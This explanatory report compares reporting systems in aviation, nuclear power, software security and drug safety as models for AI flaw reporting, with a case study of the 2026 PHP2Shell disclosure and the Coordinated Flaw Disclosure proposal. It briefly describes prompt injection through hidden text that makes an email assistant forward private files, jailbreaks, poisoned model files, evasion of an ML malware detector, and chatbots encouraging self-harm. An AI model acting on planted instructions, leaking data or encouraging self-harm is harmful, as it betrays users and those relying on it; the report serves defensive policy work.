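# Software flaw disclosure and drug safety surveillance as models for AI reporting

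## What a reporting system does, and the four models on offer

A safety reporting system is a way to get news of a problem from the people who notice it to the people who can act on it. Airlines, nuclear plants, drug makers and software companies all take part in such systems, and researchers and lawmakers are now working out what an equivalent for artificial intelligence should look like. The main practical question is who will notice when an AI system in public use begins to do harm, and whom they should tell.

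Testing before release catches only some of an AI system's risks. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that many risks depend on context and appear only after deployment, when other firms adapt a general-purpose model for their own purposes and users bring it situations that its developer never tried. Regulators also have trouble seeing what is going on, because they have fewer experts than the companies and trade secrecy keeps much of the evidence from them.

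### The vocabulary

People who work on these systems come from different fields and use the terms of those fields. The examples below all concern one imaginary product, an AI assistant that reads and answers a company's e-mail.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour that makes it possible to violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred | The assistant promises forbidden refunds to any customer who insists |
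| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability | Hidden text in an incoming message can make the assistant forward private files |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident | The company lets the assistant send messages with no human check |
| Incident | A real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation took place | The assistant sends a customer's medical records to a stranger |
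| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The assistant sends the records to a wrong address, which turns out not to exist |
| Adverse event | An unwanted occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it | A customer has a breakdown after a week of exchanges with the assistant, and nobody yet knows why |

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. It covers security holes and also behavioural flaws, such as flattery or bias, which need no attacker. Usage varies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same core definition and notes only that safety engineers favour the first word and security professionals the second. "Adverse event" comes from medicine and deliberately implies nothing about cause, because doctors would report very little if they first had to prove that a drug had injured the patient.

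### Six choices

Gailmard and colleagues use "adverse event reporting system" for any scheme, run by or with a government, that collects specified information about events from people who are required or allowed to report them. Such a scheme is passive because it waits for reports to arrive. Its designers must decide six things: which events count; what a report must contain and how people file it; who must report and who may; how soon reports are due; which bodies receive the information and how they use it; and what penalties or protections will get people to comply.

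These choices involve trade-offs. A broad definition of a reportable event catches surprises, but it can also overwhelm an agency with trivial or inconsistent reports. A voluntary scheme places little burden on companies but tends to miss a great deal. A compulsory scheme relies on companies to admit failures, yet the company that knows most about a failure usually has the most to lose by admitting it, through lawsuits, closer scrutiny or a damaged reputation. Existing systems often combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, requires manufacturers to report harms from their medicines, while doctors and patients may choose whether to report.

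For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend at first requiring reports only for a narrow class of severe events and leaving other reports voluntary. They acknowledge that such a narrow list could draw scarce regulators towards more speculative harms, when existing ones such as bias matter too.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control during an instrument approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The plane descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly cleared the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline had warned its own pilots, but no system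 existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, responded by funding a reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA has operated the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA staff screen and process each report. They send reports concerning crimes, with names included, to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports concerning accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. They delete any details that could identify the people involved from all other reports. They also return the strip bearing the reporter's name, stamped with the time of receipt, and keep no copy. After removing the names, they report urgent hazards to the FAA and other interested parties.

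The FAA promises not to use these reports in enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still record a finding, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on anyone who can use the stamped strip to prove that they filed with NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

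The system has received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA has sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations able to act on them, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, neither of which includes names. It says the reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from idle talk during the critical phases of a flight. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many crashes the system has prevented.

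Accidents are investigated separately, because confidential reports depend on what people choose to tell, while an accident investigator can look for evidence. In the TWA case, the NTSB connected the two flights only when it investigated the crash.

### Nuclear power

In nuclear power, the plant's operator does the reporting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) places primary responsibility for a plant's safety on its licence holder, and the reporting duties follow from that. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, a plant must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of an unplanned trip of a running reactor, and within eight hours if one of its principal safety barriers has seriously degraded.

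The operator must then send a written report within 60 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* lists the events that require one, some with numerical thresholds. For example, an airborne release must be reported if the concentration outside the plant, averaged over an hour, exceeds 20 times the permitted level. Operators must also report near misses, such as a condition that could have kept the plant from shutting down safely or removing leftover heat, but they need not report a single broken component if a working backup was available. The report must give the cause of each failure if known, how the staff discovered it, the maker and model of each failed part, earlier similar events at the plant, the steps planned to prevent another, and a contact the regulator can telephone.

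Even here, people disagree about how much reporting is worthwhile. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all prompt notices for non-emergency events. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations of 10 CFR 50.72*, told the NRC's regional offices in February to stop citing plants for violating five of these notice requirements until 23 November 2026, or until new rules removed them. NRC staff had concluded that dropping certain notices would save money without reducing safety. One of the five requirements covers conditions that could have disabled a safety function, which sounds important, but the memorandum kept the 60-day written report that covers the same conditions.

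Countries also share reports with each other. *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations* describes three systems run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one each for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities. The one for power plants dates from 1980 and had 37 participating countries in 2022. Each country names the people who may submit reports and pass on the lessons. Bilic Zabric and Zahradka's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience* (2012) lists the professionals who read the reports as regulators, utilities, plant staff, suppliers and research bodies. Member states sent in only 246 reports between 2015 and 2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, while NASA receives thousands in a month.

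Finally, the operators monitor one another. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants through peer review, compares their performance data and circulates reports on events so that other plants can act on them. Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member, 22 in all according to INPO. According to an older NRC text, the utilities set up this arrangement because they recognised that the conduct of any one of them affects them all.

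In an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, made the same point about newcomers and called the institute a "self-regulator". He said the industry had beaten its targets for reducing consequential events, meaning those that could be precursors of something worse, every year since 2020. This is INPO's account of itself. The utilities pay for its services and their chief executives sit on its board.

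### What aviation and nuclear power take for granted

Nuclear power and aviation both have a limited set of licensed operators, though aviation involves far more people. The FAA's bargain with them still depends on licensing, because a promise not to suspend a certificate matters only to people who hold one. Members of the public who use chatbots hold no such certificate, so the same promise would give them no reason to report.

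The reporters are also trained insiders. Anyone may write to NASA, but about 92 per cent of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026 came from pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. They know what a normal flight looks like and can tell when something is unusual. The reports usually describe discrete events, such as a reactor trip or a descent below the proper altitude. Each event has a time and a place, and an engineer can usually reconstruct what led up to it.

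These systems are backed by authorities that can investigate for themselves. The NRC assigns resident inspectors to the plants it regulates and can demand further information in writing when a report is unclear. After an air accident, the NTSB can compare what happened at one company with what happened at another, which no single airline could do in 1974.

### Software flaws and medicines

Software security developed without most of these conditions. Anyone with a computer may find a flaw in a widely used program, and the finder often has no connection with the company that made it. In response, a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) developed, in which the finder reports the vulnerability privately to those who can fix it, and publication waits for a fix or a deadline. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can share the report with them and settle the timing.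 The best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, was set up after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Reporting to it is voluntary, and Gailmard and colleagues found that, unlike NASA's system, it offers the reporter no protection from liability.

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, deals with a different problem. A rare side effect may not appear until many people have taken a drug, and a doctor who sees one case often cannot tell whether the drug caused it. Since 1962 American law has required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA, which also accepts reports from doctors and patients. FDA staff search these reports for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new or greater harm and calls for investigation. They can find harms that nobody specified in advance.

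### Where AI may not fit

Billions of people now use general-purpose AI systems, as Longpre and colleagues note, and developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially in uses they did not anticipate. Outsiders, including academic researchers, security specialists and ordinary users, therefore find many of the flaws. Some flaws affect many companies' models at once, and whoever finds one must work out whom to tell and report it to each developer separately. If a scheme accepted reports only from licensed operators, these outsiders' findings would reach it late or not at all.

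The other weak point is the reliance on discrete events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) discusses people who confided suicidal thoughts to chatbots, often over thousands of messages, and later killed themselves. Relatives have sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked proper safeguards. There may be no single message that stands out as an incident the way a reactor trip does. People in distress also harm themselves without any chatbot, so one death may not show what the product contributed. That might be visible only across a very large number of conversations.

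Counting reports does not solve this by itself, because a raw count mixes up how much people use a system, how often each use does harm, and how much of the harm anyone reports. Roughly:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use of a chatbot doubles and press attention triples the share of harms that come to light, reports rise sixfold even though the chatbot is no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched a public database of AI incidents for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each a single case. For 2025 they found twelve, some of them composite accounts covering many people, and they estimated the number of cases at between 10,014 and 110,025. Nobody could tell from those figures whether chatbots had become more dangerous without knowing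 how many such conversations took place each year, and for most AI harms data of that kind either do not exist or are not public.

The older reporting models could still suit some purposes. Few companies build the most capable AI systems, and some incidents, such as the theft of an AI model or a break-in at a laboratory, are discrete events like those recorded in a reactor log.

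## The PHP flaws of 2026: how coordinated disclosure works

PHP is a free programming language that, by common estimates, runs on about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which under certain conditions allowed a stranger to run commands on a server. Researchers had used AI models to find the flaws, but PHP itself contains no AI. The case is useful because it went through every stage of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and because secrecy failed two days before the process ended.

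After someone privately reports a flaw, the software's maintainers confirm it and write a fix. They give early notice to a few organisations that need time to prepare, and they obtain an identifier and a severity score for the flaw. They then publish the fix and the warning together. After that, everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

### From discovery to a fix

The fullest account of the case is the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that pays several of the language's developers, traces the case to 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing one of the flaws Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of another. It seemed that an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody could find a way, and problems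 with clearer consequences took priority.

PHP's security team tried to fix it. The team drafted several repairs, but each might break existing programs, give attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or require changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation has since called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources. The suspicion had arisen inside the project, so no outside finder was waiting to publish it.

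On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that provides open-source projects with security researchers and access to its models. On 11 August Calif reported that an attacker could take over a server by exploiting the problem the PHP team had first noticed in 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Another firm, Wiz, reported further methods of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. According to OpenAI's statement on the day of the fix, *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz had found both flaws independently.

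All of these finders knew whom to tell. PHP has a security team that accepts private reports, and its developers control the official code. Coordinated disclosure relies on the software having an owner like this.

Coordinated disclosure also relies on the owner being able to check the report. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that the team gives no verdict until a member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem. This is usually possible with a software flaw, because anyone with the same version and settings can repeat the attack and see whether it works. The developers had only a theory in 2024, but by August they had a demonstrated way into a server. The foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority, eventually working through weekends and around the clock, and released it 71 days after Calif's report.

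### Early notice, numbers and scores

Many people who run PHP get it from a distributor, such as a company that packages software for Linux servers, rather than directly from its developers. If the developers published a fix without warning, attackers could compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw while distributors were still preparing their packages. The developers therefore send the fix to distributors in advance, under an embargo. They may also tell companies that can block attacks on their customers, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare did in this case. Telling more organizations in advance protects more users on the day of release, but also raises the risk of a leak.

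A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center may run this stage, especially if the owner does not answer the finder. For the PHP flaws, OpenAI says it led the coalition that prepared the response, so a company whose model helped find the problem also did much of the coordinating.

The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each flaw an identifier so that everyone involved can be sure they are talking about the same one. The PHP flaws are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has operated the catalogue since 1999 with government funding, which in recent years has come through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Several hundred software companies, open-source projects and public bodies, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, issue most of the identifiers, each for a defined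 range of products.

The CVE catalogue nearly stopped in April 2025 because it relied on one government's budget. CISA extended MITRE's contract by eleven months just before it expired. Some members of CVE's board announced a foundation that would seek other sources of money, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database. CVE was still issuing numbers in October 2026, well after that extension would have run out.

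OpenAI often reserves a CVE number for a flaw in software it distributes as soon as it has confirmed the flaw and begun work on it. The entry stays private until disclosure, which may come much later. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. This makes sense because people use the CVE catalogue to learn what they must update, and customers have nothing to install when a company repairs its own servers. But most people use AI models on a company's servers, so even a serious security hole there might never get a CVE number.

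Each flaw also receives a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9 or more is critical. Scorers answer set questions, such as whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage an attack would do. The answers involve judgement, so scores can differ. PHP's developers scored the flaws at 9.2, while the security firm watchTowr scored them at 10.0, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). The basic score does not measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

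The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies CVE entries into its National Vulnerability Database and adds scores and lists of affected products, which companies use to check their own systems automatically. NIST fell far behind in 2024 and left thousands of entries without this analysis.

### How word got out

The developers had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media, with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The leak seems to have come from a forum user who had not known of any restriction (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). No technical details had leaked, but anyone who saw the posts now knew that a very serious flaw in PHP was about to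 become public.

The foundation brought its announcement forward and moved the release to Wednesday. It did not release the fix at once because distributors were still packaging it, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Then, at about 20:00 UTC on Tuesday, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread. The foundation thinks the video helped others develop attacks faster (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). It looked at several attack programs that circulated that evening and found none that worked.

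Chainguard, a security company that distributes ready-made software packages, had received the fix under the embargo, like other distributors. Early on Wednesday, before the agreed time, it published packages containing the fix. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by pointing to reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. Other evidence is mixed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the numbers leaked. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded its earliest suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on Tuesday, about two hours after Calif's video and 16 hours before the fix. Nobody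 could break into the decoys, so OffSeq's records can show only attempts.

Lorenc's argument has some merit, because an embargo stops protecting users once attackers know about the flaw. But that would have been a reason to release the fix to everybody. Chainguard instead protected its own customers first, which increased the danger to everyone else's customers.

Krazit (2026) judged in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process was in some ways a model of how researchers and AI companies can work together, until it broke down at the end. That seems fair. Several organisations, and eventually many more, kept the secret for ten weeks. Of the three breaches, one happened because a person did not know the rules, one because a company made a mistake, and one because another company decided that the rules no longer applied, so none required a hostile insider.

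### After the fix

Publishing a fix protects only the people who install it. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the Wednesday. The security service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15 per cent, used versions that PHP's developers no longer support and that the official patches did not cover. These figures count addresses where PHP was visible, not confirmed vulnerable servers. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

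Reports differ on how much harm followed. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote on 30 October that mass hacking had largely been averted. Five days later Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an attack that was ravaging servers. By December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the reaction had been excessive. Even if there was little damage, it would be hard to tell whether the preparations had worked or the flaws had been harder to exploit than people feared.

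### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI already had rules for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's products. It announced them in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) because it expected more capable AI to make such disclosure necessary. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers open-source and commercial software, whether a person or an AI agent finds the flaw.

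On the day of the PHP fix it proposed something more specific, a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. As part of the testing, they have the strongest AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
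2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older version, a hosting company might test a temporary protection, and a security firm might write filters that block malicious traffic.
3. Responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the plans for disclosure are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, service providers and operators.
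5. After the fix is out, responders publish guidance and help operators to install it.

OpenAI would use three criteria to decide who gets early access: the organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations would face the same criteria, which matters because early access is also a commercial advantage. The maintainers would make the final decision. Each participant would receive only what its work requires, which might be a working attack or just a list of signs of a break-in to look for in its logs.

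These criteria would probably not have prevented the October leaks. Calif had found the flaw itself, so no rule about access could have kept the company from knowing about it. Chainguard was a distributor that had many users to protect and packages to prepare, and it showed that it was willing to break an embargo only when it broke this one. The plan's provisions for changing the timetable look more useful. Participants would reconsider the date if attackers began to exploit the flaw, if word of it leaked, if a public code change revealed it, or if a stalled repair was putting users at greater risk. Applying the last of these provisions in 2024 might have forced a decision on the repair that PHP's security team could not agree on.

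OpenAI has left several questions open, including how long embargoes should last and how to fix old versions that no longer receive updates. It also asks whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to regain administrative access to systems they own or manage so they can patch them.

### Why finders set deadlines

A finder who reports a flaw privately has little power over whether the company fixes it. In the 1990s some companies ignored such reports for months or years, and frustrated researchers began to publish flaws immediately. That put pressure on the companies, but it also told attackers about the flaws before users had any protection. A deadline is a compromise in which the finder keeps quiet for a fixed period and then publishes whether or not a fix exists.

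The length of that period varies. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, made 90 days the best-known standard. That gives most companies time to write, test and distribute a fix, but doesn't let them put the report aside indefinitely. Users also have an interest in the deadline, because the finder can never be sure that nobody else knows about the flaw. During an embargo, attackers may be using a flaw that users don't know exists.

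The PHP case gives some support for deadlines. PHP's developers fixed the problem in 71 days when several outsiders were waiting, after leaving it unresolved for about two years when nobody outside was. The outsiders may not be the only reason for the faster fix, since by August the developers also had proof that the flaw was dangerous.

### The arithmetic of rediscovery

How much an embargo achieves depends on how soon someone else is likely to find the same flaw. Suppose that the chance of this is the same every day. Then:

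chance of rediscovery during the embargo = 1 − exp(−length of embargo ÷ average time to rediscovery)

If others take 900 days on average to find the flaw, the chance that one of them finds it during a 90-day embargo is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10 per cent. If they take 90 days on average, the chance is 1 − exp(−1), or about 63 per cent.

| Average time to rediscovery | 30-day embargo | 45-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
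|---|---|---|---|
| 900 days | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 90 days | 28% | 39% | 63% |

The averages here are illustrative rather than measured. A shorter embargo lowers the risk by 35 percentage points when rediscovery is fast. When rediscovery is slow, the reduction is only seven points, which may not be worth the extra pressure on maintainers.

However, the assumption of a constant daily chance is doubtful. When a new AI model comes out, many researchers may use it to search the same popular software within a few weeks. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day, and Calif was using OpenAI's model. Wiz reported it 13 days later. If discoveries come in bursts like this, much of the danger arises in the first few weeks, and reducing an embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents less than the table suggests. The formula also counts every new finder, including OpenAI and Wiz, which did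 no harm by finding the flaw and helped PHP's developers.

A deadline that passes before the fix is ready also puts users at risk. Had Calif published 30 days after its report, on 10 September, attackers would have known about the flaw for 41 days before the developers released their repair. Without publication, and with an average rediscovery time of 90 days, the chance of someone else finding the flaw during those 41 days was about 37 per cent. A shorter deadline therefore helps mainly if it makes the fix arrive sooner, or if users can protect themselves in the meantime.

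### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has decided that the risk of rediscovery now outweighs these costs. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces new limits for flaws that Anthropic reports to other companies and open-source maintainers from 1 January 2027.

| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a flaw of high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
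| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Turning to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Waiting after a fix before giving full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic gives two reasons. The old limits were based on how fast people write fixes, and AI models can now help with that work. They were also based on the idea that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, but when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. It gives no rate, so outsiders cannot yet tell which row of the rediscovery table is more accurate.

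The new limits have exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the owner if the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or if a repair requires changing a shared technical standard. The limits also do not apply to flaws that an AI has found and no person has reviewed.

Some maintainers have missed even the old 90-day deadline. Anthropic reported a number of serious flaws more than 90 days ago that it has not yet published, and it is giving those maintainers 30 more days. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic might answer that this shows how little a generous deadline achieves, but it could equally show that the maintainers have more work than they can do.

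### The load on maintainers

The main objection to shorter deadlines is that they add pressure on people who are already overloaded. Daubois describes PHP's security team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 CVE entries and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, about one a day. The team uses AI to help sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

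AI has made reports much cheaper to produce. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, recounts how the firm and its AI tools found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week of Patch the Planet. The firm calls the output of such models a "firehose" and says that maintainers with little time must separate the real flaws from plausible mistakes. A few months later, an automated system described in OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user greater control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw.

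The AI companies are trying to reduce the burden they create. Anthropic promises to include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project. OpenAI gives projects in its programme credits to use its models, and Trail of Bits has built tools that help them remove duplicates and draft fixes. OpenAI reports that Linux maintainers are quickly patching the flaws it finds.

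Linux may not be typical, though, because large companies employ many of its developers. PHP had few people who understood the relevant code well enough to change it. Its developers had several possible repairs in 2024, but deciding which one would do the least damage to everyone else's software held them up. A model can draft a patch in minutes, but the maintainers still have to make that decision, and a 30-day deadline would give them less time to find out what the patch breaks.

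## Coordinated Flaw Disclosure: the 2024 proposal to extend the software model to AI behaviour

PHP's developers could settle a report by repeating the attack and seeing whether it let them into a server. Reports about an AI model's behaviour are harder to settle. If an applicant complains that a hiring model marks down people from one neighbourhood, the company can reply that every model makes some mistakes, and it can change the model the next day without telling anyone.

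Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a procedure for reporting AI flaws in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Cattell belongs to AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference, and the other two work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They wanted to keep the practice of reporting privately to the company first, but extend it from vulnerabilities to flaws. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the purpose and limits the developer has stated for a model. This is narrower than the usual sense, because it depends on what the developer has written down.

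### Why a CVE number was not enough

The CVE catalogue lists only vulnerabilities, and many well-known complaints about AI involve no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Nobody had broken into it or stolen anything from it, so there was no vulnerability to list.

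People also expect models to make some mistakes, such as a spam filter letting some spam through. The filter's maker learns very little from a report of one missed message, and even thousands of missed messages might require only a routine update to the training data. Cattell and colleagues think such a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter at will. At the other extreme, a developer may consider some errors unacceptable even once. The paper leaves where an error falls between these extremes to case-by-case judgement.

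A software patch changes particular lines of code, while fixing a problem in a model may require its developer to retrain it, redesign it or give it a different purpose. When a model runs on its developer's servers, users cannot see which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem once the company has changed the model.

The catalogue's treatment of machine learning was already uneven. Apart from bugs in programming libraries such as PyTorch, Cattell and colleagues found two machine-learning entries. One concerned an e-mail filter made by Proofpoint, which revealed so much about its scoring that an attacker could build a copy of the model. The other concerned LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, which let an attacker use the model to run their own code. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found that it could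 get malware past Cylance's antivirus products by adding extra text to the malicious file. The CERT Coordination Center published a warning, but the flaw never received a CVE number. This seems backwards, since fooling Cylance's model took much less than copying Proofpoint's, which required a great many scored examples.

### How far CVE reaches AI now

The CVE Program has since moved closer to this proposal. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which took effect that August, numbering authorities cannot assign or refuse a number solely because a product uses AI. Getting past a detector, as in the Cylance case, does not normally count as a vulnerability, but it may if the product's maker explicitly claims to detect the pattern that it missed. A company's claims about its product can therefore determine whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability, which is close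 to what Cattell and colleagues wanted for AI behaviour in general.

A product's maker often decides first whether a flaw gets a number. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme decides. OpenAI has this role for its own products, and Anthropic gained it on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), invented facts and other problems with a model's output. Anthropic excludes the same kinds of problem from its main bug bounty and gives a separate e-mail address for them.

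NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this division. The chip maker argues that a CVE number should help users find and repair a particular product. Bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to misleading inputs are properties of machine learning as a whole, so assigning a number to each model would add nothing to what everyone knows. It allows a possible exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify the bad file and stop using it. This is a reasonable account of what the catalogue is for, but it overlooks biases specific to one version of a model, which customers who knew about them could avoid by switching to another version.

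The boundary has proved hard to draw. The CVE Program (2025) recorded in January that a working group's survey on AI vulnerabilities had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the group had drafted a guide for companies that release AI products. It covered prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and faults that let a model file run malicious code when someone loads it. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications and few in the models themselves.

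Disclosure of a conventional software flaw in an AI product can work much as it does for other software. CVE-2026-78379 concerns Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's toolkit for AI agents. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, the entry became public at 19:05 on 25 August 2026 and gave version 0.8.5 as the one to install. The entry was updated 15 minutes later, and the listing showed no known attacks.

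The programme's newer work on AI is mostly about using AI to find ordinary software flaws, and its catalogue still does not cover biased models. More than 700 people registered for a forum on finding flaws with AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for AI companies that want to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's products.

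### How a report would proceed

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure starts from a model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it works. Cattell and colleagues want the card to cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, since a filter may block hate speech that the model alone would produce. The card's "intent" section gives the system's purpose and as many measurable promises as the vendor can make. The "scope" section mainly lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within a year.

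The proposal illustrates this with sample entries for a malware detector. The vendor promises a false positive rate of 0.001, meaning the detector wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. The promise applies to the cumulative data of each customer with more than 100 devices. The vendor also admits that attackers can disguise malware by packing it, and says it has no plans to prevent this. A report about packed malware would therefore be out of scope, but a customer who got more false alarms than promised could complain.

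The reporter submits one or more inputs, the outputs that the system should not have produced, and an argument that these contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the argument, and then whether the problem is in scope and violates a stated intention. It can reject the report on any of these grounds, or ask for more data if the samples seem incomplete or lopsided.

A reporter whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel. In ordinary software disclosure, the finder of a rejected flaw can publish it and let others repeat the attack. With a hosted model, the vendor may be the only one able to check. The panel could see confidential data that the vendor would not show the reporter, and could recognise the flaw even if the vendor objected. Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and vendors to settle most cases between themselves, and suggest that the expert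 panels others have proposed for auditing AI could hear the rest.

Once the vendor or the panel accepts a flaw, an automatic system stores the samples and reruns them periodically, because the problem may return in a later version of the model. The vendor can also add the samples to its training data, but a model trained on them may then pass the re-test and still fail on similar cases. The vendor would therefore have to keep some samples out of training or collect new ones for testing.

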